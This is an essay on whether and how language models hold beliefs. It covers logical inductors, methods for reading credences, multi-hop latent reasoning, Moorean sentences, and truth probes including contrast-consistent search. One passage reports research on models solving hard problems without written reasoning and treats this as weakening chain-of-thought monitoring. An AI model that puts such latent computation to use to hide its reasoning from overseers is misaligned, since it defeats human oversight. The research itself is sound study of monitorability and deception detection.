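On day n, a trader's holdings have a value in each world that makes the sentences in D_n true and obeys the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not". Many of these worlds are impossible, because they violate arithmetic in ways that nobody has yet found. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all such worlds, is bounded below but not above. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

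For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on its profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any process of deduction there is a computable logical inductor. They require that a tiny change in price never cause a sudden change in what a trader buys. If such a trader buys a share at one price and sells it at a higher one, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. Roughly speaking, the algorithm combines more and more traders into one and looks each day for prices at which the combined trader would not trade.

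A logical inductor's prices converge, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are coherent. Theorems have a price of 1, refutable sentences have a price of 0, and if φ and ψ exclude each other, the price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their prices. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that credences with these properties are equivalent to weights on consistent worlds. He also wanted credence in a generalisation to approach 1 as a reasoner checks more of its instances. No computable method can satisfy this condition and be coherent in the limit, so logical inductors don't satisfy it.

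More surprisingly, logical inductors can assign high probabilities to theorems before their proofs appear. Suppose an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof of φ_n will not appear until long after day n. If the price of φ_n on day n kept falling below, say, 0.9, a trader could profit, as before, by buying each time and waiting for the proof. Where there is no pattern to find, the prices match the frequencies. If the digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

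None of this determines a logical inductor's credence on any particular day. For each number n, let φ_n be whichever of "n is prime" and "n is not prime" is true. A program can find φ_n by trial division in time polynomial in n, so the inductor's credence in φ_n on day n approaches 1 and, from some day onwards, stays above 0.99. But the theorem does not give that day, which may come long after day 6,299, so the inductor's credence in "6,299 is prime" on day 6,299 could be anything.

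Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days. We could price every sentence, including "1 + 1 = 3", at $1 for the first million days, and the market would still meet the criterion, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a million days. They call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

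We therefore cannot use the criterion to judge whether an actual system's credences are reasonable. A trained neural network answers a question after a finite amount of computation, and any finite record of its credences could be the opening prices of a logical inductor. Hacking's bookmaker, given a fixed amount of time to think, provides a more useful test. In one or two steps, the bookmaker could find a guaranteed profit against an agent that offers to pay a total of £1.30 for the tickets on m and ¬m, but not against one that gives m a credence of 0.29.

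## Applying the models to a language model's answers

Hacking's bookmaker can test a language model's credences only if the model has credences and we can find out what they are. Both assumptions need defending, and so does the simpler assumption that a language model believes anything at all.

### Grounds for ascribing belief

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of belief, which dates from the 1970s, is the least demanding. On this account, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that uses its beliefs to get what it wants. Chess programs pass this test, because we can predict a strong program's next move well by asking what a player who knew the rules and wanted to win would do. Language models pass it for many questions. However, a perfectly rational agent draws every consequence of its beliefs, so if we treat a language model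 as one, we will predict that it never gets a question about primes wrong. To predict its mistakes, we need a theory of which consequences it draws, and the models of limited reasoners are attempts at such a theory.

Other philosophers identify belief with a disposition to act. Soysal's account, for example, counts Ola as believing what she is ready to act on. A language model can act in ways other than answering questions. If it accepts that a school has 6,299 students, it should also use that figure when it drafts an order for exam papers. If it answers "yes" to the direct question and then orders 5,000 papers, it has only some of the dispositions that go with the belief.

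In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) grant that a language model has internal states that represent the world, but argue that this doesn't make those states beliefs. Carrying information is not enough, because tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife and the snow has no beliefs. Representing the world is not enough either, because there is nothing wrong with imagining something false, while a false belief is defective simply because it is false. They conclude that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.

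A network that has only learned to predict text does not meet this condition. Its internal states are supposed to help it predict the next token, so a false picture of the world would be better for it to have than a true one if it improved those predictions. Later training can change what the states are for. If human raters reward truthful answers, training selects the states partly for their contribution to truthfulness. A camera, or training text that developers chose because it was true, might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues admit that the exact requirement is unclear, since raters can only reward what they believe to be true.

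The condition also bears on closure. Unlike people, who learn from a world without contradictions, a language model learns from text that is full of them. On this account, a network that only predicts text is not required to be consistent, but one trained for truthfulness is, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true.

The three grounds can lead to different conclusions about the same network. A network that only predicts text might pass Dennett's test, but Hofweber and colleagues would still deny that it has beliefs. Their condition depends on how a network developed, and two networks with different histories could give identical answers. Testing a network's answers therefore cannot settle whether it has beliefs in their sense, though it can show what the network believes if it believes anything.

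### Reading credences from answers

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a language model believes something. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Put the question "Is it the case that p?" to it, and let as(p) be the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes" and "sure". Let ds(p) be the total probability of replies that dissent. Its credence in p is then

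cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose that p is "6,299 is prime", that "yes" has probability 0.42 and "no" 0.18, and that the remaining 0.40 goes to replies that neither assent nor dissent. The credence in p is then 0.42/(0.42 + 0.18), or 0.7.

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) considers and rejects a formula of the same form. Some of the remaining 0.40 may belong to "probably" or "unsure", which express an attitude to p just as "yes" does, and there is no obvious way to combine a probability of 0.42 for "yes" with one of 0.12 for "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out on purpose. They want to ask whether a language model's hedges match its credence, which would be partly circular if the hedges helped to define the credence. That is a good reason to leave hedges out, but it does not show that the formula measures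 confidence without them. Keeling and Street also point out that rewording the question changes the probabilities, so the formula yields a different credence for each wording.

Keeling and Street also doubt the two other common methods. One is to ask the language model how confident it is. Its reply is drawn at random from several it might have given, so no single reply is reliable. The other is to ask the question many times and count the answers. The counts depend on the temperature, a setting the user chooses, which exaggerates or flattens the differences between probabilities. In the example, a credence of 0.7 at temperature 1 would become 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and 0.60 at temperature 2. Keeling and Street think researchers can deal with this by using the temperature from training and sampling from all the tokens. Even then, nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should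 match a degree of belief.

They conclude that language models may well have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and most of the figures researchers report could be false even if they do. This seems right if credences are internal states that explain behaviour. For Dennett's purposes, a number like 0.7 only needs to predict something besides the answers it came from, such as which bets the language model accepts.

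### What each theory needs from a network

The same requirement applies to the formal models of belief. Each has a part that determines what the agent believes, such as its accessible worlds or its awareness set. Because all of these models can fit any finite record of answers, a model of belief explains a language model's answers only if researchers can learn about this part from evidence other than the answers.

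Accessible worlds are the hardest to find in a language model, because no known component stands for a whole world. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, suggest treating each prompt as a world. They describe a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, and sample the views by asking the same question after many different opening sentences. If the language model calls 6,299 prime after 90 of 100 openings, the claim holds in worlds with a total weight of about 0.9. These worlds resemble the weighted worlds that generate credences, but they come from the answers they are supposed to explain. In the paper's formal model, each world also obeys the truth tables, but the language model's answers after a given opening might not.

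An awareness set is easier to check. If the set represents the concepts a language model has, researchers can search the training data for a concept, or invent one that cannot have been there. If it represents the sentences the language model is considering, they can see which sentences are in the prompt, but the set then includes everything anyone asks about, because the question is part of the prompt.

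In an access table, the elicitation conditions are the prompts and settings, which researchers control completely, but they learn about the information in each row from the model's behaviour. They can still fill in a row from some of the behaviour in that condition and use it to predict the rest. For example, if a language model states the number of students correctly when drafting a letter, they would predict that it will also order the right number of chairs in that letter.

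Researchers can count inference steps as layers, lines of written reasoning, or facts that the network must look up in succession to answer a question. These counts don't depend on whether the answer is right, but none comes with a list of inference rules.

The algorithmic approach fits language models best. The algorithm is the network together with the procedure that turns probabilities into text, and developers have a complete copy of both. They can also set the computation bound in advance, for instance by allowing 200 tokens before the answer. Soysal's local algorithm gives a single answer to each sentence, so the approach must be adjusted for a language model, which may answer the same sentence differently on different occasions. Researchers could always take the most probable token, or count a "yes" only if it comes up in at least 95 of 100 trials. Either rule is a choice about what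 to call belief. Developers can also have the algorithm without understanding it, and they usually have to run it to find out what it will answer.

### Facts recalled in one direction

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a failure they called the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity child when given the parent only 33% of the time. Language models trained on invented facts of the form "A is B" did no better than chance when given B and asked for A, though they could reverse the fact if it was in the prompt. In 2024 other researchers reduced the problem by also training on text in reverse order. Wu and colleagues still cite the curse as an example of inconsistency, but the figures come from language models now several generations old.

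Elga and Rayo's phone book example describes the failure better than a breakdown of closure does, even though the missed step is trivial ("Ann is Bob's mother" entails "Bob is Ann's child"). The network has the information but can find it only from one of the two names, just as Jack can say where Beatrice Ogden lives but not who lives in 23-H. Soysal's model might not capture the failure, because it relies on yes-or-no questions. "Is Bob Ann's child?" contains both names, so a network that cannot find Bob's name from Ann's could still answer "yes".

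### Joining two facts

A stricter test of closure is to teach a network two facts separately and ask for something that follows only from both. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a city called Showing". They trained four language models further on these facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, and reworded each training question 30 times. For 450 pairs, the training included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer, so that the networks could learn how to join facts. They kept the combined questions about the other 243 pairs for the test.

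All four networks recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they answered most of the combined questions when they could first write a sentence such as "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing". When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two networks whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the correct city was about as improbable as one picked at random from the other answers, so even the probabilities did not favour the correct answer.

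One possible cause is the order of the layers, though it doesn't seem to explain the whole failure. If the network stores Russ's marriage in a late layer and Hay's birthplace in an early one, a forward pass is already beyond the layer with the birthplace when it retrieves Hay. But if facts were spread across layers at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training only the early layers on the marriages and only later ones on the birthplaces. Accuracy stayed at chance, as it did when they rewarded an activation in the tenth of 32 layers for representing Hay.

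The networks could, however, combine two invented facts that had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a network could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

Several of the theories have trouble explaining these results. If each document creates its own fragment, fragmentation explains why the network combines facts from one document but not from two. It does not explain why the network combines an invented fact with a real one that it learned elsewhere. An awareness model can treat Hay as the step that the network overlooks, like the theorem that the forgetful student did not have in mind. But then the training that rewarded a representation of Hay should have helped, unless it failed to produce a usable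 one. A step-based model must specify how much computation each inference takes, and here that amount depends on where the premises came from, even for the same inference. The algorithmic model is consistent with all of these results, but only because it does not predict them. It implies that the networks believed the conclusion only if the bound on computation allowed a sentence of written reasoning.

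Later language models do better with facts learned in ordinary training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without written reasoning. Guessing the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

| Language model | Two facts in succession | Three facts in succession |
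|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No language model did much better than chance with four. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning, and so counted any reply that showed reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that Gemini also reasoned without showing it, which would have inflated its scores.

Other results from the same work suggest that much of the difficulty is in retrieving the facts. When the prompt repeated the problem and included a table of all the possible facts for each stage, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every question that needed two or three facts and over 75% of those that needed four. Opus 4's score on questions that needed two facts rose from 31% to 52% when the facts were better known. Language models were also better at adding up several facts, which they can look up in parallel, than at using each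 fact to find the next. Counting premises would not capture this difference, and neither would Schwarz's observation about how many facts a person can put together.

Small networks still often fail at questions that require an intermediate step. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested networks of up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on questions about the year of someone's birth. When one fact was enough, every network scored at least 99.1%. When the answer depended on an intermediate person, only the largest networks of the standard design reached about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing if 500 tokens of background text came first.

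Networks can also lose the ability to combine facts they still remember. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built networks that run their layers twice and pass the intermediate answer back to the start as if it were a new word. Two of the three versions answered almost every two-fact question when trained to predict only the answer. When trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, the networks first improved at these questions and then got worse, although they still recalled both facts.

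### Answers that change with the context

If a language model believes something, an irrelevant sentence should not change its answer. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding on-topic but unhelpful openings to questions, such as "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. For each question, they sampled 30 answers with such openings and 30 without, and scored how similar the two sets were. The main study covered 16 language models and six benchmarks.

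Stable answers were more often correct. Wu and colleagues measured this by the probability that a correct answer has a higher score than an incorrect one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Averaged over the 16 language models, the probability for stability was 0.917 on simple arithmetic problems and 0.823 on short factual questions, but only 0.597 on high-school statistics. Stability did better than asking the same question repeatedly on all six benchmarks. The language models' own statements of confidence gave probabilities between 0.490 and 0.542, which is close to guessing and supports Keeling and Street's doubts about that method.

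If a language model's answer stays the same when the prompt changes, that is evidence that the model would rely on it in more than one situation, as the dispositional view requires. This stability is not evidence that a particular answer is true, because a mistake can be stable too. A theory with one set of accessible worlds has no natural way to describe an answer that changes with the prompt. An access table can put prompts that get different answers in different rows, but if every opening sentence needs its own row, the table only lists the answers.

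### "p, but I don't believe that p"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true. Both halves of "p, but I don't believe p" are true for an agent that has overlooked a truth p. If the agent believed the whole sentence, and also believed each half, it would believe p and believe that it doesn't believe p. The standard semantics allows this unless we add the principle that whoever believes p believes that they believe it.

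Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models recognize the absurdity. They turned each of 200 propositions into an ordinary sentence ("p, but that's okay"), a Moorean one ("p, but I don't believe that") and a contradiction ("p, but it isn't"), and asked 12 language models whether a speaker called Robin made sense in saying each one. All but one of the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often and the contradictions least, with the Moorean ones in between, as people do. Rewording a Moorean sentence did not make it more acceptable. When Robin was only reading the first half from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points without written reasoning and 53 with it.

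The language models may still not have been reasoning about what Robin believed. Zheng and colleagues also asked the models what they would say in various situations. When the evidence showed p but the speaker did not believe it, the models said they would assert only that p was false. Yet when asked who might say the Moorean sentence, they included a speaker in that same situation. Their written reasoning often relied on discussions of the paradox in their training data, and some models mentioned Moore by name in over 89% of cases.

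The experiment concerns judgments about another speaker, so it does not test whether a language model's own assertions agree with its reports about its beliefs. Testing that would require asking the model whether p is true and, in a separate conversation, whether it believes p. Answering "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second would be a Moorean combination, equivalent to saying "p, but I don't believe p". The algorithmic model allows this because the two questions count as different sentences and the definition does not require their answers to agree.

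### Written reasoning as a computation budget

Written reasoning helps with joined facts because later forward passes can use the intermediate results it records. Once a network has written "Hay", the next pass starts from the first layer with that name in its input, so it no longer matters which layer stores Hay's birthplace. Each written token also adds another pass through all the layers, so the number of tokens allowed before the answer is a natural bound on computation.

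But a longer text doesn't necessarily contain more reasoning. Greenblatt had language models process the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question and before the answer. The numbers were irrelevant to the problem, yet with them Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 46% to 60% for two facts and from 18% to 34% for three. Opus 4's score for two facts rose from 17% to 31%. The networks apparently used the extra positions for computation that never appeared in the text. "Without written reasoning" is thus a looser bound than "without extra computation", and a language model can believe more under it.

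In 2026 researchers also found that language models can do much more within the first bound than before. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested this with mathematics problems. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Tech), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way. The institute's report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), treats such changes as a problem for oversight, because people who check a system by reading its written reasoning will see less of how it reached its answer.

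In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) traced the ability to lower perplexity and changes in the network's design. Lower perplexity means that the network predicts ordinary text better after its first stage of training. A post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped network, one that runs some of its layers repeatedly. Such a network can do much more computation per token than an ordinary one of the same size.

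Soysal set the limit for people at a few seconds because whatever someone can answer that fast is readily available to them. Ruling out written reasoning used to set a similar limit for language models, since it excluded nearly everything that took several steps. Under that same limit, GPT-6 Astra would count as already believing the solutions to problems that take a good student 40 minutes, though we would not say the student believed the solutions before she began. Either we accept that the network has far more beliefs than a person with the same information, or we lower the limit by measuring the computation itself, for instance as the number of layers the input passes through, counting repeats. The second option makes different designs easier to compare, but the first fits the dispositional view better, because a network that can answer at once can also act on the answer at once.

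The change causes more problems for step-based models. The best candidate for an inference step was a line of written reasoning, and there are no lines to count when a language model solves a hard problem without writing anything.

### The school with three budgets

The answers in the next table are invented for illustration. Someone tells a language model that a school has 6,299 students, then asks whether the school has 6,299 students (s), whether 6,299 is prime (m), and whether the number of students is prime (q). The language model answers once without written reasoning, once after at most 60 tokens of it, and once after at most 2,000, which is enough for the 22 divisions. A "no" counts as belief in the negation. Both step-based models start from the immediate answers and elementary arithmetic. The rows after the first list which of the three sentences and their negations each theory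 counts as believed.

| | No written reasoning | Up to 60 tokens | Up to 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented answers | s: yes; m: no; q: no | s: yes; m and q: "I don't know" | s, m and q: yes |
| Standard semantics | All six | s, m, q | s, m, q |
| Awareness as vocabulary, with at least one accessible world | Nothing fits | s, m, q | s, m, q |
| Unrestricted impossible worlds | s, ¬m, ¬q | s | s, m, q |
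| Access table, one row per budget | s, ¬m, ¬q | s | s, m, q |
| Bjerring and Skipper's steps | s, ¬m, ¬q | s, ¬m, ¬q | s, m, q, ¬m, ¬q |
| Step logic | s, ¬m, ¬q | s, ¬m, ¬q | s, m, q |
| Algorithm with a bound | s, ¬m, ¬q | s | s, m, q |

The standard semantics and the awareness model fail whenever the language model's answer is wrong or is "I don't know", because m is true at every possible world.

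The step-based models get the middle column wrong. There the language model has withdrawn a hasty "no" without proving the opposite, and neither theory has a step for doing that. Bjerring and Skipper's reasoners also keep the guess ¬m after the proof of m, because their worlds only gain sentences. Step logic drops both m and ¬m when they clash, then derives m again from the divisions. In the closed-school example, the same rule made the agent give up something it had seen, but here it gives the right result, because ¬m was only a guess and can't be derived again from any premises.

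Three rows match the answers in every column. The impossible worlds match because we chose them to match. The access table matches if its first row includes worlds where people use "prime" differently. It predicts that the language model will also act on ¬m in other tasks that leave no room for written reasoning. The algorithmic row matches only if the budget is part of the question, because otherwise a larger bound could not remove the belief in ¬m. It also predicts that, as the budget grows from 60 to 2,000 tokens, the answer to m should change to "yes" at about the length the divisions need, and at a larger budget for a larger prime. Researchers can check this without deciding what the language model believes.

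## Finding beliefs in a network's activations

A language model's answers depend on the wording of the question and on how much text it is allowed to write before answering. Many researchers therefore look for its beliefs in its activations, partly hoping to detect deception. Their usual tool is a truth probe, a probe trained to tell true sentences from false ones.

### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers collect sentences whose truth they know, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They run each sentence through the network and record one layer's activations at the last token, usually the full stop. Information in a language model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole sentence. The probe used by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, is typical.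 It computes

p = σ(w · h).

Here h is the list of activations, minus their average over the training sentences, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w · h is the sum of the activations in h, each multiplied by its weight. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until p is close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones. Researchers call w a truth direction, because moving the activations along it raises p.

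A real layer may have 4,096 activations per token, but two are enough for an example. If h is (0.5, 0.3) and w is (1, 2), the sum is 1.1 and p is about 0.75.

The probe's output of 0.75 measures only how closely the activations resemble those of sentences that the researchers labelled true. It may not be the network's credence, because the probe might have picked up something else that those sentences share, such as being widely accepted.

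The probe's success does at least depend on something the network has learned. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and on a copy with random weights. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true sentence above a random false one. The probes scored 1.0 on the trained network and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random copy, where guessing would give 0.5.

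Suppose a probe gives "6,299 is prime" a high score. The weakest conclusion is that the network encodes the sentence, so that one could tell from the activations what the input was about. A stronger conclusion is that the network encodes it as true, meaning that the activations distinguish true sentences from false ones and group this one with the true ones. A still stronger conclusion is that this grouping guides the network's behaviour, in which case changing the grouping alone should change what the network says or does. The dispositional account of belief requires the grouping to guide behaviour, but a probe cannot establish that it does, because a probe only reads activations.

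### Contrast-consistent search

Training a probe on labelled sentences requires people to know which ones are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a sentence and its negation cannot both be true.

The method turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". It subtracts the average activations of each group, so that the probe does not simply detect the words "yes" and "no". It then looks for weights that minimise the average of this loss over all pairs:

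loss = [p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]².

The first term is zero when the two outputs sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises outputs near 0.5. The method's final answer to a question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

In the table, m is "6,299 is prime". The last two rows use the incoherent credences from the earlier discussion of weighted impossible worlds.

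| Outputs for m and ¬m | First term | Second term | Loss | Final answer for m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 and 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.85 |

If a network had credences of 1.0 and 0.3 in every such pair, a probe that read them perfectly would have a loss of 0.18. The search would instead select any direction with a lower loss, whatever that direction represented. Models with impossible worlds allow for such a network because they drop the law that the two credences sum to 1. Contrast-consistent search assumes this law, so it cannot find the credences of a network that violates it throughout. For the same reason, finding a direction with coherent outputs is no evidence that the network's beliefs are coherent.

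Occasional incoherence is less of a problem. If only 10 pairs in 1,000 have outputs of 1.0 and 0.3, they add 0.0018 to the average loss. The search could then find the right direction from the other pairs, and the probe would show the incoherence in those 10. But researchers would have to look at both outputs, because a final answer of 0.85 can come from either of two opposite kinds of incoherence.

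The second term also penalises reasonable uncertainty. An agent with credences of 0.29 and 0.71, based on how common primes are, has a loss of 0.084. Burns and colleagues interpret this term as the law of excluded middle, that every sentence is either true or false. But on its own the term gives no penalty to outputs of 0 and 0 and its maximum penalty to outputs of 1 and 1, so it is closer to the law that a sentence and its negation are not both true.

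In the original experiments, contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2% accuracy over five language models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. When the prompt contained wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but contrast-consistent search remained accurate. This suggested that a network could encode the truth even when its answers imitated the errors in the prompt.

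### What the search finds instead

Many features other than truth satisfy the same law. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every way of dividing questions into two groups corresponds to a probe with zero loss. For example, a probe could give 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. The two values always sum to 1 and neither is ever close to 0.5, so the loss is zero, but they only indicate whether the number of letters is even or odd.

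The theorem does not show that training would find such a probe. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews, and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many separated the two added words perfectly. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice about whether the review was positive, and the probes predicted her opinion.

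The result about Alice is more worrying for anyone looking for beliefs, because a language model has to track what the people in a text think. Its activations may therefore contain several coherent sets of opinions, and the loss doesn't favor the network's own, if it has any.

The coherence law also contributes less to the method's success than the name suggests. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested each term of a slightly corrected loss separately on five sets of sentences. Accuracy was 81% to 100% with only the term that penalises indecision, but 60% to 70% with only the consistency term. The consistency term does worse because a direction in which the activations hardly vary can also make the outputs sum to 1. Penalising indecision favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, and when the sentences in each pair are built to differ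 in truth, truth is often one of those directions. Schouten and Bloem propose judging consistency relative to how much the outputs vary.

Later methods have not solved the problem of competing features. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods, including probes trained on easy labelled examples and applied to harder questions. Most methods sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt was about factual accuracy. No method was reliable, and combining them only partly helped.

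### Four standards for a belief-like state

If coherence alone cannot identify beliefs, researchers need further tests. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and each standard fits some models of belief better than others.

Accuracy means that the state should mostly match the facts on questions where we expect the network to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts with sentences about whether it is raining rather than about monetary policy. If the network were logically omniscient, "6,299 is prime" would be as fair a test as "7 is prime". Because its computation is limited, the test should contain only sentences that it can settle within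 a stated computation bound. Otherwise a probe that correctly reads the network's uncertainty will look inaccurate.

Coherence requires the state to be roughly consistent, or to roughly obey the laws of probability, and to stay the same when we reword a sentence without changing its meaning. It also requires that a method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" work for their conjunction. Taken strictly, these demands lead back to the standard semantics, where logically equivalent sentences always have the same credence. Herrmann and Levinstein accept approximate coherence, as they would for people.

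However, an overall degree of coherence does not separate blatant failures from subtle ones, whereas a test with Hacking's bookmaker would. Herrmann and Levinstein also explain why even a perfectly coherent feature may not represent the network's beliefs. For every possible world w, the feature "true at w" is perfectly coherent, but nearly all of those worlds differ from the one the network is supposed to believe in.

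Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs from activations to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. This suits a believer with a single set of accessible worlds. A believer with divided belief states might store information about cities and numbers differently and still have beliefs about both. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and allow that a network could track the truth in a piecemeal way. So if a network fails uniformity, that is evidence that it lacks a single belief-like representation, but not evidence that it lacks beliefs.

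Use is the standard closest to Soysal's account and to access tables, since both define beliefs by what an agent can do with them. To test whether a network uses a belief, researchers push the activations for a sentence towards falsity and see whether performance gets worse. For example, if they do this to "umbrellas help keep people dry" and the network starts recommending a newspaper for a rainy walk, it was probably using that information. Less simple cases are hard to interpret without some idea of what the network is doing, because true beliefs are as useful for lying as for speaking honestly.

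Strict coherence and uniformity are standards for an omniscient believer with one belief state, while a limited believer can meet the standards of use and of accuracy on suitable questions. The first results fit this division fairly well. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, found that large language models did well on accuracy and use but only moderately on coherence. Probes trained on varied data gave the same truth direction across subjects. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another.

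### Negations, conjunctions and counts

Negation is the simplest test of coherence, because adding "not" should reverse a sentence's truth value. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts on negated sentences too. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

Bao and colleagues attribute such failures to the networks. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics, including animals, cities and inventors, and tested them on the negations of those sentences. The probes failed on all six topics with the small Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. However, the threshold for success was low, since they counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance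 level.

The choice of layer also matters. Poulis and colleagues probed every layer of four models and reported most fully on the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new sentences of the same form. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, because it scored falsehoods like "The city of Paris is not in France" above truths like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both forms. Bao and colleagues had read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found this change still under way, which may explain some of the failures with that model.

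The probe at layer 7 gives incoherent results about whether Paris is in France, probably because the early layers encode the association between Paris and France and have not yet combined it with "not". An impossible-worlds model would also fit these results easily, by treating the network as believing both that Paris is in France and that it is not. A probe may give incoherent results because the network's beliefs are incoherent or because the probe reads the wrong feature, and researchers cannot tell which from the results alone. If they always attribute incoherent results to the probe, they can never find an incoherent believer. They need separate evidence of how the network uses what the probe reads, such as the network acting on a sentence in one task and on its negation in another.

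Truth directions carry over to some compound sentences. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple sentences and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions in Llama-3.1-8B. All the probes did better than chance, and on three topics they did noticeably better with conjunctions than with disjunctions.

Probes have more difficulty with sentences that take more steps to evaluate. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", and equations with up to three operations. Probes trained on these tasks began to succeed at later layers than probes trained on simple facts. With only two cities, the counting task behaved like an ordinary conjunction, probably because the network can check each city separately without keeping a count. Probes trained on one task also transferred much worse when a few more steps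 were necessary.

We would expect this on the algorithmic account. A network can't encode a sentence as true based on a calculation it has not yet done, so a probe at a given layer can read only results computed by that layer. Choosing which layer to probe is therefore similar to choosing a computation bound. If the network cannot do the 22 divisions in one forward pass and has not memorised the answer, no layer will encode "6,299 is prime" as true for the right reason.

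### When the answer ignores what the network encodes

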